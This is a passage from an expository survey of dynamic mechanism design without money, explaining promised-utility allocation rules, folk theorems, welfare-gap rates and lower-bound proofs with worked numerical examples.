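The achievable set therefore grows with γ, and a result from the theory of repeated games shows how far. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome in a repeated game. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended this result to games in which players see only a public signal that depends on everyone's actions. Roughly, it showed that patient enough players can reach any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than it could secure alone. Levin states the theorem for any closed set of outcomes that stays away from the edge of what is feasible. For each such set, players can reach every outcome in it if their discount factor exceeds some threshold below 1.

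The theorem mainly requires that deviations be detectable from the distribution of public signals, and that one player's deviations be distinguishable from another's. Lies about private utilities do not always meet this condition. In the running example, an agent that always reports 1 − u when its utility is u produces reports that look just like honest ones over time, since both are uniform between 0 and 1. Past reports cannot expose this agent, so the planner's response to each report must make lying worse for the agent than telling the truth.

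Fudenberg and colleagues also proved what Miller describes as a folk theorem for games with independent private utilities and finitely many possible values. Balseiro and colleagues note that the 1994 result implies that a planner can approximate the first-best allocation in a version of their model with finitely many utilities, if γ is close enough to 1.

Patience helps because it makes promises move less each period, so they are easier to keep inside a set. Suppose the planner restricts promises to a set whose smoothly curved edge lies slightly inside the frontier, and owes a promise on that edge. Today's allocation can deliver a little more than the planner owes, which moves the average continuation promise back inside the set by a distance roughly proportional to 1 − γ. Continuation promises also move sideways along the edge depending on the reports, by distances proportional to 1 − γ.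 Because the edge is smoothly curved, these sideways steps take a promise outside the set only by an amount proportional to (1 − γ)². When γ is close enough to 1, the inward movement exceeds this amount, and every continuation promise stays inside.

The folk theorem does not give the allocation rule or the promises that a planner would need in practice. According to *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013), the results of Fudenberg and colleagues do not identify an equilibrium for any particular discount factor below 1, so a planner whose agents have a γ of 0.9 cannot use them to tell whether it can keep the promise (0.3, 0.3). The theorem also gives no rate at which the loss shrinks as agents become more patient, and Blanchard and Jaillet set out to find one.

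A planner could use an indirect rule, such as giving the resource to the highest report and letting agents exaggerate. However, Balseiro and colleagues observe that it is hard to work out how agents would report in an equilibrium that approximates the first-best. A truthful mechanism avoids this problem because each agent's strategy is to report its utility.

### Computing the achievable set

For a particular γ, the planner can find the achievable set numerically. It starts with a box in which every agent can receive up to its average utility, as if the planner could give the same resource to everyone at once. This box is certainly too large, so the planner applies B repeatedly to shrink it. Each application removes promises that the planner could not keep even if it could deliver everything in the current set. Gurkan (2019) proves that the sets converge to the achievable set in *Dynamic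 Mechanism Design without Money*, a dissertation that includes the joint work with Balseiro and Sun.

In the running example the box is a square with sides of 1/2, so its largest total promise is 1. If the agents were honest without incentives, k applications of B would reduce that total to 2/3 + (1/3)γᵏ. Getting within 0.01 of the first-best would take 34 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 350 when it is 0.99. Starting from the full-information set skips these steps, and Gurkan found that the procedure converged faster this way. In Gurkan's calculations for two agents, the achievable set grew with γ and appeared to approach the full-information set.

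Each step takes a lot of computation because the computer has to find the best allocation probabilities and promises for every combination of reports. Gurkan describes a set by the largest weighted total it allows for each list of weights α, so each step requires solving an optimisation problem for every α. These problems are linear, but there are infinitely many possible reports and weights, so the computer has to use a grid of selected values.

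The grid grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has 20 possible reports and the weights, which add up to 1, vary in increments of 0.05. Two agents have 400 combinations of reports and 21 lists of weights. Each combination's promises must respect the limit for each list of weights, so there are 8,400 deliverability constraints. Five agents have 3.2 million combinations and 10,626 lists of weights, so there are about 34 billion constraints. The computer must solve a problem of this size for every list of weights, at every step.

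Researchers who compute equilibria of repeated games face similar difficulties. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) tracks the corners of the set instead of using a grid, but the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a prisoners' dilemma with two players, two actions and two public signals, the program took about 64 hours to reach the 17th step. Smoothing the edges of the set at each step cut this to about 10 minutes, with some loss of accuracy. Karabegovic leaves games with more than two players to future work.

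If the planner stops the procedure early, the resulting set contains every promise the planner can keep, but may also contain some it cannot. The planner can therefore rule out any promise outside the set, but cannot safely make a promise just because it is inside. For games in which players see each other's actions perfectly, Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin published a method in 2003 that also approximates the achievable set from the inside.

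Knowing the exact achievable set would not be enough to run an allocation scheme because, as Gurkan notes, the procedure for computing it does not directly provide a mechanism for delivering each promise. Balseiro and colleagues therefore look for a smaller self-generating set with an explicit rule, and use a slightly shrunken copy of the full-information set.

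## How is a mechanism built that keeps its promises whatever is reported?

The planner can vary an agent's promise with the other agents' reports, as long as the agent's average promise for each report it might make stays the same. How the planner does this determines whether it can keep its promises after every combination of reports. Suppose γ is 0.9, the planner owes each agent in the running example 1/3, and the highest report wins. The interim promise is then W(v) = 0.352 − v²/18. If the planner gives each agent its interim promise, two reports of 0 leave it owing 0.352 to each agent, or 0.704 in total, which is more than the 0.667 that the first-best allocation yields. Two reports of 1 leave it owing 0.593 in total, much less than it could deliver.

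### Offsetting one promise against the other

Since the high and low totals average out, the planner can smooth them. It gives agent 1 its interim promise, minus the amount by which agent 2's interim promise exceeds its average:

W₁(v₁, v₂) = W(v₁) − [W(v₂) − 1/3] = 1/3 − (v₁² − v₂²)/18.

Agent 2's promise is defined symmetrically. The term in square brackets does not depend on agent 1's report, and it averages zero when agent 2 is truthful. So each report gives agent 1 the same expected promise as before, and agent 1 has the same reason to tell the truth.

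| Reports | Promises without the offset | Total | Promises with the offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.352, 0.352 | 0.704 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.316, 0.343 | 0.659 | 0.307, 0.360 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.296, 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.278, 0.389 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.296, 0.296 | 0.593 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |

With the offset, the total never changes, and whatever one agent loses the other gains.

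Balseiro and colleagues use this device and note that it resembles a scheme for agents who can pay money. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published that scheme in 1979, as did Kenneth Arrow. Each agent receives a payment equal to the expected effect of its report on the others, and the others fund it, so no money enters or leaves the group. In the running example, agent 1 would pay agent 2 a net (v₁² − v₂²)/2. The change in promises above is that payment times 1/9, the factor that converts this round's utility into promises when γ is 0.9.

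When the planner favours one agent, a unit of promised utility to one costs more than a unit to the other, so the planner has to hold a weighted total constant instead. Let αᵢ be agent i's weight at the relevant point of the frontier. The general rule for n agents is

Wᵢ(v) = Wᵢ(vᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) × the sum over the other agents j of (αⱼ/αᵢ) × [Wⱼ(vⱼ) − the average of Wⱼ].

The weighted total α₁W₁ + … + αₙWₙ is then the same whatever the agents report. With two agents, all possible promises lie on a straight line parallel to the frontier at the point used to set the weights.

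Holding the weighted total constant keeps promises away from the frontier at least as well as any other choice. Promise keeping and the allocation rule determine the total's average, so the planner cannot change it. If the total varies, it must sometimes exceed that average, and those are the cases in which promises could cross the frontier.

Even with the offset, no truthful rule can keep the promise (1/3, 1/3). Reports of 1 and 0 lead to the promise (0.278, 0.389), but when agent 1 gets 0.278, agent 2 can get at most 0.384. Any two unequal reports lead to a promise the planner cannot keep, because the straight line touches the curved frontier at the first-best point and lies outside it everywhere else. More patience shrinks the excess but does not remove it. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces it from 0.005 to 0.00004.

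The planner therefore has to start with promises slightly inside the frontier. Suppose it owes each agent 0.3 and the highest report still wins, so the average promise falls to 0.296, as in the earlier example. Reports of 1 and 0 now lead to promises of 0.241 for agent 1 and 0.352 for agent 2. Even if we shrink the frontier to 90% of its size, the planner can promise agent 2 up to 0.353 when it promises agent 1 0.241, so the new promises stay inside the smaller set.

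### The mechanism of Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun

Balseiro and colleagues turn this into a rule for every promise in a shrunken copy of the full-information set, made by multiplying each point of the set by a factor F slightly below 1. In each round, the planner finds the weights, allocates the resource and updates the promises.

The mechanism raises all agents' promises by equal amounts until they reach the edge of the shrunken set, then divides them by F to get a point on the true frontier. It uses the weights that belong to that point and gives the resource to the agent with the highest weighted report. It then computes the new promises from the interim formula and the offset, using the same weights.

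One illustration uses the running example with F = 0.8 and promises of (0.125, 0.325). Raising both promises by 0.03 gives (0.155, 0.355), on the edge of the shrunken set, and dividing by 0.8 gives (0.194, 0.444), on the frontier. At that point, agent 1 wins only if its report is more than 1.72 times agent 2's. With γ = 0.9, reports of 0 from agent 1 and 1 from agent 2 change the promises to about (0.150, 0.293). Agent 1 has given up its claim and will find it easier to win next time. If the reports are reversed, the promises become about (0.062, 0.344).

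Balseiro and colleagues prove that a higher report or a higher promise never lowers an agent's chance of winning today. They also prove that an agent's next promise never rises when its own report rises and never falls when another agent's report rises.

### When a promise gets close to zero

The offset can push a small promise below zero, which no planner can deliver. Suppose F and γ are both 0.9, and the planner has promised agent 1 only 0.05 and agent 2 as much as the shrunken set allows. Agent 2's weight is then six times agent 1's, so any unexpected change in agent 2's promise requires an opposite change six times as large in agent 1's. After reports of 1 from agent 1 and 0 from agent 2, agent 1's promise would be about −0.006.

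Balseiro and colleagues avoid this by setting a threshold. Once either agent's promise falls below it, the planner ignores reports and switches permanently to the fixed lottery that delivers the current promises. In the illustration above the threshold is 0.1, so the promise of (0.062, 0.344) would trigger the lottery. Agent 1 would win 12% of the time and agent 2 69%, and the planner would keep the resource in the remaining 19% of rounds.

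With two agents, the lottery can always deliver what the planner owes because the scale F is tied to the threshold. In the running example, F equals 1 − threshold/0.5. The shrunken set then meets each axis at 0.5 minus the threshold, so neither promise can exceed that amount. If one promise is below the threshold, the two therefore add up to less than 0.5, which a lottery can provide. The threshold must also be high enough that a promise above it cannot fall below zero in one round. Less patient agents need larger changes in promises, so the threshold must be higher and the scale lower.

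The fixed lottery no longer works for three or more agents. Suppose three agents have uniform utilities and the planner owes them 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25. These promises total 0.51, more than any lottery can deliver, although one of them is nearly zero. The planner can still keep them by giving the first agent a fixed 2% chance of winning in every round and running the two-agent mechanism for the other two with the remaining 98%. If another promise later falls below the threshold, that agent also gets a fixed chance, and the mechanism continues with the others.

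Under this recursion, each time an agent drops out, the remaining agents' promises must already fit inside the set for the smaller group, so the planner needs more room from the beginning. In an illustration with three agents, a threshold of 0.0167 goes with a scale of 0.8, while the two-agent mechanism would allow a scale of 0.967 at the same threshold. The guarantee that Balseiro and colleagues prove for larger groups is correspondingly weaker.

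### How the promises move over time

Balseiro and colleagues simulated the two-agent mechanism 100 times in each of two settings with uniform utilities. They started each simulation from the point in the shrunken set with the highest total welfare. Gurkan gives the discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Scale F | Threshold | Starting promise to each agent | Average rounds until the lottery | Weight of all later rounds |
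|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9969 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.267 | 409 | 28% |
| 0.9985 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 1,396 | 12% |

Until the lottery began, the two promises stayed close to each other, so the weights were nearly equal and the allocation was nearly first-best. Both promises drifted down, and once one crossed the threshold, welfare per round dropped sharply.

The drift follows from promise keeping. In the first setting, the planner owes the agents 0.533 in total per round but delivers about 0.667 in the early rounds, so the gap between 0.667 and the total promise grows by a factor of 1/γ each round. The gap starts at 0.133 and reaches 0.467 when both promises have fallen to the threshold of 0.1, which takes about 400 rounds when γ is 0.9969. The same calculation gives about 1,430 rounds for the second setting. Both figures are close to the simulated averages.

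When the lottery begins in the first setting, the planner owes each agent roughly 0.1, so each wins about a fifth of the time and the resource goes unused in more than half of all rounds. The planner may not deliver more than it owes, and the starting promises already fixed total welfare at 0.533 per round. The mechanism delivers most of this welfare early and wastes resources later, when discounting makes the waste matter less.

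In both settings the threshold is 32 or 33 times 1 − γ. If that ratio holds generally for uniform utilities, the scale falls to 0.5 when γ is about 0.992. The proof of Balseiro and colleagues does not cover smaller scales, so their guarantee applies only to very patient agents. The example with promises of 0.3 shows that individual rounds can still work at much lower values of γ.

### Aiming at a ball instead of a shrunken copy

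A shrunken copy of the full-information set is a natural target if its frontier is smoothly curved. Balseiro and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every utility in the range is equally likely, up to a constant factor. If utilities can take only a few values, the frontier has corners, and a small sideways step at a corner can take a promise well outside. The Promised Utility Mechanism of Blanchard and Jaillet avoids this by replacing the shrunken copy with a ball (a disc when there are two agents), which is smooth whatever the shape of the frontier.

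The planner chooses a ball with centre x and radius r, close to the part of the frontier with the highest welfare. It also chooses a margin δ, such that a larger ball with the same centre and radius r + δ would still fit inside the full-information set. Suppose the planner owes the agents a promise on the edge of the ball. In each round, it does the following:

1. It draws a line from the centre through the promise and continues for a distance δ, to a point on the edge of the larger ball.
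2. It uses the allocation rule with which a planner who saw every utility would deliver that further point. The agents therefore receive slightly more today than they are owed on average.
3. It computes the interim promises from the allocation rule, as before.
4. It offsets the promises against one another so that they can move only at right angles to the line from the centre.

The overpayment in step 2 moves the average next promise towards the centre by δ(1 − γ)/γ, and the reports then move the promise only sideways from that average. If the new average is at distance d from the centre and the largest sideways step is s, then by Pythagoras's theorem the promise stays in the ball as long as d² + s² is at most r². Blanchard and Jaillet prove that this holds for every report if the margin is large enough, and that the margin can be smaller when the ball is larger or the agents are more patient.

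The running example shows how little room the promises can have. Let γ be 0.99, and take a ball around (0.2, 0.2) with a radius of 0.1686 and a margin of 0.02. The larger ball, which includes the margin, just touches the frontier at (1/3, 1/3). In that direction, the promise on the edge of the smaller ball is about 0.319 for each agent. The planner gives the resource to the highest report, which delivers 1/3 to each agent, and the average promise falls by 0.00014. Reports of 1 and 0 then move one promise down and the other up by 0.005, to (0.314, 0.324), which is 0.1685 from the centre and still inside the smaller ball. Without the offset, two reports of 0 would lead to promises of 0.321 each, which is 0.1707 from the centre and outside the ball.

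That calculation covers one point of the ball. The proof has to cover every point and any number of agents, so it uses cruder bounds on the sideways steps.

### Promises outside the ball

Promises can also lie off the edge of the ball. Blanchard and Jaillet define the mechanism on a larger region that contains the ball, the no-information set, every mixture of the two, and every smaller promise. To keep a mixed promise, the planner mixes the corresponding rules. For example, if the promise is halfway between (0.319, 0.319) and (0.5, 0), the planner gives the resource to agent 1 half the time regardless of the reports, and follows the ball's rule the other half. The next promise is likewise halfway between (0.5, 0) and the promise the ball's rule produces. If the planner owes an agent less than the mixture provides, it scales down that agent's chance of winning and next promise in the same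 proportion.

This construction needs no separate rule for promises near zero. Only the part of the promise that comes from the ball changes with the reports, and that part always stays in the ball, so the whole promise stays in the region. The construction also avoids the recursion for three or more agents.

Blanchard and Jaillet change the offset too. In the earlier version, every agent absorbs part of every other agent's surprise (the gap between its interim promise and its average), multiplied by the ratio of their weights. Suppose three agents have weights of 1, 1 and 0.01. If the first agent's interim promise is 0.001 above its average, the third agent's promise has to fall by 0.05. In the new version, the agent with the largest weight absorbs the surprises of all the others, the agent with the second-largest weight absorbs that agent's surprise, and the rest receive their interim promises.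 The weighted total is still constant, but no promise swings widely because of division by a tiny weight.

Blanchard and Jaillet also simulated their mechanism with γ = 0.99 and two agents who have very different utilities. The first agent's utility is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. The second agent's lies between 0 and 1, usually near one of the ends. They kept the same larger ball and compared margins of 0.04 and 0.01, showing ten sample paths for each.

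In both cases, the promises started on the edge of the smaller ball and drifted towards the edge of the no-information set, where the planner can keep them by lottery. With the margin of 0.04, they moved away from the ball's edge readily. With 0.01, they stayed near it for about the first 500 rounds, and by then the remaining rounds had less than 1% of the total weight, so the lottery phase barely reduced the agents' total payoff. The smaller margin also lets the planner start closer to the frontier, so the agents receive more in total.

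The inefficient phase is milder than in the earlier mechanism. As the lottery's share of the mixture grows, the planner overcompensates less and the promises drift more slowly. They settle at levels the planner can meet with a lottery that always gives someone the resource, so the resource does not have to go unused.

Neither margin comes with a proof. For these utilities and γ = 0.99, the general formula requires a margin wider than the full-information set. Blanchard and Jaillet acknowledge that its constant may be far too cautious. The simulations support that view, but ten paths cannot rule out a rare sequence of reports that takes a promise out of the region. A planner who wants to use a small margin should directly check the largest possible step from each point of the ball.

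### Paying for a chance instead of the resource

In both mechanisms, a higher report leaves an agent with a smaller promise of future allocation, whether or not it wins. Suppose the planner owes each agent 1/3, γ is 0.9, and agent 1 reports 0.6 while agent 2 reports 0.7. Agent 1 loses, and its promise rises by 0.007. If it had reported 0, it would also have lost, but its promise would have risen by 0.027, which is 0.02 more.

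Balseiro and colleagues acknowledge that planners may find such lotteries unappealing. They would prefer a rule in which only the agent that receives the resource gives up some of its promised future allocations, while the others may be compensated. They leave open whether such a rule can approach the first-best allocation. Blanchard and Jaillet also list mechanisms without lotteries as an extension still to be worked out.

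Agents may also find the random draws hard to accept. An agent with a fixed 20% chance of winning each round has about an 11% chance of getting nothing in ten consecutive rounds, and its promise does not rise to make up for the bad luck. It also has to trust that the draws are fair. In the model of Balseiro and colleagues, the planner publishes the winning probabilities but not the outcomes of the draws. They add that revealing the outcomes, or basing later allocations on them, could not improve the result in the limit of very patient agents.

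### Truthful on average, or whatever the others report?

A related objection is that both mechanisms are incentive compatible only at the interim stage, so an agent who learns what the others reported may do better by lying.

Suppose again that the planner owes each agent 1/3, and agent 1's utility is 0.5. An agent that reports v gives up future utility equivalent to v²/2 in this round, so agent 1 gives up 0.125 by reporting honestly. If agent 1 learns that agent 2 has reported 0.1, it can win by reporting slightly more than 0.1, giving up only about 0.005. If it learns that agent 2 has reported 0.8, an honest report would still give up 0.125 but wouldn't win the resource. Agent 1 would do better to report slightly more than 0.8, giving up about 0.32 to win a resource worth 0.5. The planner therefore has to collect the reports in secret and all at once. Food banks that talk to each other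 before reporting could undermine the mechanism.

Ex-post incentive compatibility is a stricter requirement. It makes honesty each agent's best choice in every round whatever the others report in that round, provided that everyone is honest afterwards. Balseiro and colleagues note that the added constraints can only lower the welfare the planner can reach for a given γ. They do not settle whether a planner who meets this requirement could still approach the first-best as agents become more patient.

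With money, a mechanism can meet the stricter requirement and still be efficient. Yoon shows that a dynamic version of the Groves mechanism, the family that includes VCG, does both, and that no other kind of mechanism does.

The running example gives reason to doubt that promises can match this. If the highest report wins, honesty is best against every rival report only if the winner's promise falls by 1/9 of the loser's report, apart from adjustments to each agent's promise that depend only on the other's report. These adjustments contribute equally to the sum of the total promises after reports of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and to the sum after (0, 1) and (1, 0), because each adjustment appears once in each sum. The winner's reduction applies only after (1, 1), because the loser's report is 0 in the other three cases. The first sum is therefore 1/9 less than the second, so the planner can no longer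 use an offset to hold the total constant across all four cases.

Some reports must then raise the total above its average, by an amount proportional to (1 − γ)/γ. The inward movement that must offset this rise is proportional to the same factor, so more patience reduces both in the same proportion. The margin therefore could not shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1, at least while the highest report always or nearly always wins. A planner with money avoids this problem because it can let the agents' total payments vary and keep the difference.

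Interim truthfulness protects an agent only while the others report truthfully, so collusion can still harm it. For games repeated over a fixed number of rounds, *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) presents a mechanism that guarantees honest players a minimum utility even if everyone else conspires to harm them, rather than making honesty the best reply. In an example with three players and no transfers, the players can secure per-round utilities that approach about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 by reporting honestly. The total shortfall caused by the absence of transfers grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round becomes negligible in a long game.

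## How is the welfare cost measured, and how fast does it shrink?

Both mechanisms start from promises slightly below the frontier, so the agents receive less in total than under the first-best allocation. The social welfare gap is the smallest such loss a planner can achieve without money. In average units, it equals first-best welfare minus the largest total promise in the achievable set. In the running example, it is 2/3 minus the largest U₁ + U₂ that any truthful rule can deliver.

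The gap can also be read as a regret per round. Regret is the difference between the highest utility in a round and the utility of whoever received the resource. If the utilities are 0.4 and 0.9 and agent 1 wins, the regret is 0.5. If the planner keeps the resource, it is 0.9. Blanchard and Jaillet define the planner's aim as minimising

(1 − γ) × the expected value of [ regret(1) + γ regret(2) + γ² regret(3) + … ].

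A rule's welfare and its expected regret always add up to first-best welfare. The rule with the most welfare therefore has the least expected regret, which equals the gap between its welfare and first-best welfare.

Because of discounting, early rounds count for more than late ones, so a rule can have a small gap and still waste the resource in most rounds far in the future. How close γ is to 1 depends partly on how often the planner allocates. If an organisation allocates once a week and γ is 0.99, its agents weight a benefit one year away at about 59% of the same benefit today. With γ at 0.999 the figure is 95%, which is probably closer to how a charity or a computing centre values next year's benefits.

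### The price of doing without money

Running a second-price auction in every round achieves the first-best allocation, so the best mechanism with money also achieves first-best welfare. Blanchard and Jaillet point out that the social welfare gap measures the combined loss from not seeing the agents' utilities, from agents acting in their own interest, and from giving up payments.

The last reading assumes that money is worth the same to everyone. If the poorest agents find it hardest to pay, as Prendergast feared for food banks, an auction would also fall short of the first-best, so the gap overstates what the planner loses by not charging.

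The gap also weights every agent's utility equally. A planner who cares twice as much about one agent can double that agent's utilities in the calculation, and all the results below still apply.

### How wide a margin the planner needs

The gap arises because the planner stays a margin δ below the frontier, and a simple comparison shows how large δ must be.

In the ball mechanism, if the planner aims today's allocation δ beyond the promise, the average next promise moves inwards by about (1 − γ)δ when γ is close to 1.

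The reports move the promise sideways in steps of at most about c(1 − γ), where c depends on the utilities but not on γ.

If you stand on a circle of radius r and walk a short distance s in a straight line along the tangent, you end up outside the circle by about s²/(2r). Here that distance is c²(1 − γ)²/(2r). The promise stays inside the ball if the inward pull is at least as large:

(1 − γ)δ ≥ c²(1 − γ)²/(2r), which means δ ≥ c²(1 − γ)/(2r).

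This is why a larger ball, whose edge is flatter, needs a smaller margin.

In the running example, the frontier at the first-best point (1/3, 1/3) has a slope of −1 and a second derivative of −3, so the best-fitting circle there has a radius of 2^(3/2)/3, or about 0.94. Reports of 1 and 0 move one promise up and the other down by (1 − γ)/2, a step of length 0.71(1 − γ). The required margin is therefore 0.5(1 − γ)/(2 × 0.94), or 0.27(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the margin is 0.0027, which lowers total welfare by about 0.0038 out of 0.667, or 0.6%.

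A whole ball of radius 0.94 does not fit inside the full-information set, because promises cannot be negative. The largest ball that fits and touches the frontier at the first-best point has a radius of 0.195. With it, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.014 at γ = 0.99 and a welfare cost of about 0.02. The cost is five times as large but still proportional to 1 − γ. Blanchard and Jaillet also show how to join an arc of a large circle to smaller balls on either side, which they need for frontiers much flatter than this one.

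Balseiro and colleagues make the same comparison for their shrunken copy of the full-information set. They approximate the distance from the next promise to the frontier by a linear term and a quadratic one. The linear term comes from the inward pull and is the same for all reports. The quadratic term comes from the sideways step and the curvature. They choose the scale F so that the linear term always outweighs the quadratic one, which puts F below 1 by an amount proportional to 1 − γ. Their mechanism delivers F times first-best welfare, so its loss is also of order 1 − γ, meaning that the loss lies between two fixed multiples of 1 − γ once γ is close enough to 1.

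### What a corner costs

The calculation changes if the frontier has a corner at the first-best point, as it often does when utilities can take only a few values. Suppose agent 1's utility is 1/4 or 3/4 and agent 2's is 1/2 or 1, with each pair of values equally likely. Agent 1 has the higher utility only when it draws 3/4 and agent 2 draws 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The first-best allocation therefore gives agent 1 an average utility of 0.1875 and agent 2 an average of 0.625, for a total of 0.8125. Always choosing agent 2 would give a total of 0.75.

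The frontier consists of straight segments. On one side of the first-best point, the planner sometimes gives agent 2 the resource in the one case where agent 1 should win. Lowering agent 1's payoff by 0.03 this way raises agent 2's by only 0.02. On the other side, the planner sometimes lets agent 1 win when its value is 3/4 and agent 2's is 1, so raising agent 1's payoff by 0.03 lowers agent 2's by 0.04. Total welfare falls by 0.01 in both directions, a third of the amount agent 1 gains or loses. In the running example, moving 0.03 away from the first-best point lowers welfare by only 0.00135, because the frontier is rounded there and the loss grows with the square of the distance.

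A ball cannot reach a corner of the frontier. In this example the frontier turns by about 19 degrees, and a ball that touches both segments stops short of the corner by 1.5% of its radius. A smaller ball gets closer but needs a wider margin.

The best compromise depends on the size of the sideways steps. If agent 1 has a utility of 1/4, claiming 3/4 would raise its chance of winning from 0 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. If agent 2 has a utility of 1/2, it would gain 1/4 by claiming 1. Penalties of exactly these sizes, offset against each other, move the promises sideways by at most 0.27(1 − γ), so the required margin is about 0.035(1 − γ)/r. The total loss is smallest when r is about 1.6√(1 − γ).

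| γ | Radius of the ball | Margin | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
| 0.9999 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

The gap is of order √(1 − γ), so reducing 1 − γ by a factor of ten reduces the radius, the margin and the gap by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

### Why the shape of the frontier sets the rate

Following the promises over time also helps explain the difference between the two rates. Each round moves them sideways by an amount proportional to 1 − γ, in a direction that depends on the reports. These steps partly cancel, as in a random walk, so after t rounds a promise has typically moved a distance of order (1 − γ)√t rather than (1 − γ)t. Because of discounting, roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter, and over that time a promise typically moves a distance of order √(1 − γ).

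If the frontier has a corner, the loss is proportional to this distance, so it is of order √(1 − γ). If the frontier is smoothly curved, the loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so it is of order 1 − γ.

For the running example, this reasoning also gives a rough estimate of the constant. After reports v₁ and v₂, agent 1's promise moves by (1 − γ)(v₂² − v₁²)/2. The average square of that step is (2/45)(1 − γ)², so after t rounds the average squared distance from the first-best point is t times as large. Total welfare falls by 1.5x² when the promise is at distance x from that point, so the expected loss in round t is about t(1 − γ)²/15. Averaged over all rounds with discounted weights, the loss is about (1 − γ)/15.

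At γ = 0.99 this estimate is 0.0007, about a sixth of the circle calculation's result. The circle has to contain the promise after the worst possible reports in every round, while this estimate uses typical reports. The estimate is not a proof, because it assumes that the edge of the achievable set curves about as sharply as the frontier.

Dividing the estimated average loss of (1 − γ)/15 by 1 − γ gives a total discounted loss of 1/15 over the whole future. This is a tenth of what the first-best allocation produces in a single round, and it does not grow as agents become more patient. With a corner, the total discounted loss grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − γ), so more patient agents lose more in total even though they lose less per round.

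Some frontiers fall between these two cases. If moving a distance x from the first-best point reduces welfare by x^a, with a between 1 and 2, then by the random walk argument the gap should be of order (1 − γ)^(a/2). Blanchard and Jaillet prove upper and lower bounds of this order for two agents. If the frontier is completely flat at the first-best point, which can happen when agents often tie, the gap can be far smaller than 1 − γ.

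### A guarantee for any utilities

The corner is the worst case. Blanchard and Jaillet prove that the gap is at most of order √(1 − γ) for any number of agents and any bounded utilities.

The proof uses the fact that a planner can always withhold the resource. A planner who can give two agents 0.1875 and 0.625 can also give either of them any smaller amount, so the full-information set contains the whole rectangle between zero and the first-best point, however sharp the frontier is. The planner then fits a ball into the rectangle's first-best corner, with its radius r and margin δ both equal to the same fixed multiple of √(1 − γ). This satisfies the margin condition, because δ × r is a fixed multiple of 1 − γ. With two agents, the nearest point of the ball is about 1.8r from the first-best point, so the loss is also of order √(1 − γ).

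The argument needs a small change if the first-best allocation gives an agent nothing, or gives an agent the resource every time that agent has any use for it. In either case there is no room for a ball around the agent's promise. The proof first removes these agents, which is possible because the planner does not need to know how large their utilities are, and then applies the ball argument to the rest.

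Earlier results were weaker. The folk theorem gives no rate at which the welfare cost shrinks. In 2009, Mingyu Guo, Vincent Conitzer and Daniel Reeves published a mechanism that secures at least 75% of first-best welfare if agents are patient enough, but Balseiro and colleagues note that it need not get closer to first-best as patience increases. In the running example, 75% of first-best welfare is 1/2, which a coin toss also achieves.

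### Why no mechanism can do much better

An upper limit on the loss leaves open whether a better rule could lose less. For two agents, Balseiro and colleagues show that no truthful rule can have a gap smaller than order 1 − γ when both agents draw their utilities from the same distribution and that distribution has a smooth spread of values.

The proof uses an easier version of the planner's problem, in which the planner can see one agent's utility in every round, so only the other agent can lie. Any upper limit on welfare in the easier problem also applies to the original one. In the easier problem, the planner has only one promise to keep track of, and the best welfare the planner can achieve is a function of that promise.

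Finding an upper bound on the function is easier than finding the function exactly. A candidate function is an upper bound on true welfare if it is at least as large as the best the planner could get from one more round followed by the candidate. Balseiro and colleagues try quadratic functions and choose the coefficient that gives the lowest bound. This bound equals first-best welfare at γ = 1 and drops at a strictly positive rate as γ falls below 1, so the loss is at least a fixed multiple of 1 − γ when γ is close to 1. They mention that a more common shortcut, checking truthfulness only in the first round, does not give the right rate when utilities are continuous.

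Blanchard and Jaillet prove a more general result for frontiers of any shape. They draw a ball that cuts off a small cap around the first-best point from the rest of the full-information set. If the cap sticks out of the ball by no more than a certain multiple of (1 − γ)/r, the planner cannot keep any promise in the cap, except possibly in a thin layer next to the ball. Apart from the constant, this bound equals the margin their mechanism needs.

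The proof runs by contradiction and uses the same geometry as the mechanism:

1. Suppose the planner can keep some promises in the cap beyond that thin layer, and take the one farthest from the ball's centre.
2. Today's allocation must deliver a point at least as far out in that direction. Otherwise the average next promise would have to make up the difference, and would lie farther out than the farthest promise the planner can keep.
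3. Today's allocation is therefore also in the cap, and close to the first-best. Such an allocation has to favour some agent more when its utility is high than when it is low, so truthful reporting forces that agent's promise to be lower after high reports.
4. Split the possible outcomes into two halves, according to whether that agent's utility is above or below its median. The average promises after the two halves lie apart by at least a fixed multiple of 1 − γ.
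5. The midpoint between them is only slightly closer to the centre than the farthest promise. By Pythagoras's theorem, at least one of the two is then farther away than the farthest promise, which is impossible.

In the running example, the planner's promise to agent 1 averages 0.25(1 − γ) less after a utility above 1/2 than after one below it. This gap is small, 0.0025 at γ = 0.99, but the planner cannot avoid it while still giving the resource to the right agent.

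For a smooth frontier, a ball with a fixed radius leaves a cap whose height is of order 1 − γ, so the gap is at least of that order. Blanchard and Jaillet show that this lower bound holds for any number of agents whose utilities have a bounded density, unless one round is already enough. At a corner, the argument uses balls that shrink with √(1 − γ), and the cap's height is also of order √(1 − γ). This result covers the agents with utilities 1/4 or 3/4 and 1/2 or 1, so √(1 − γ) is the true rate for them.

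Both lower bounds rely on the incentives of only one agent, so a planner that saw everyone else's utilities would still face a loss of the same order. The rates therefore also apply to a planner that has its own use for the resource, such as a laboratory that lends out an instrument it also uses. Blanchard and Jaillet treat such a planner as one more agent whose utility is public.

### More than two agents

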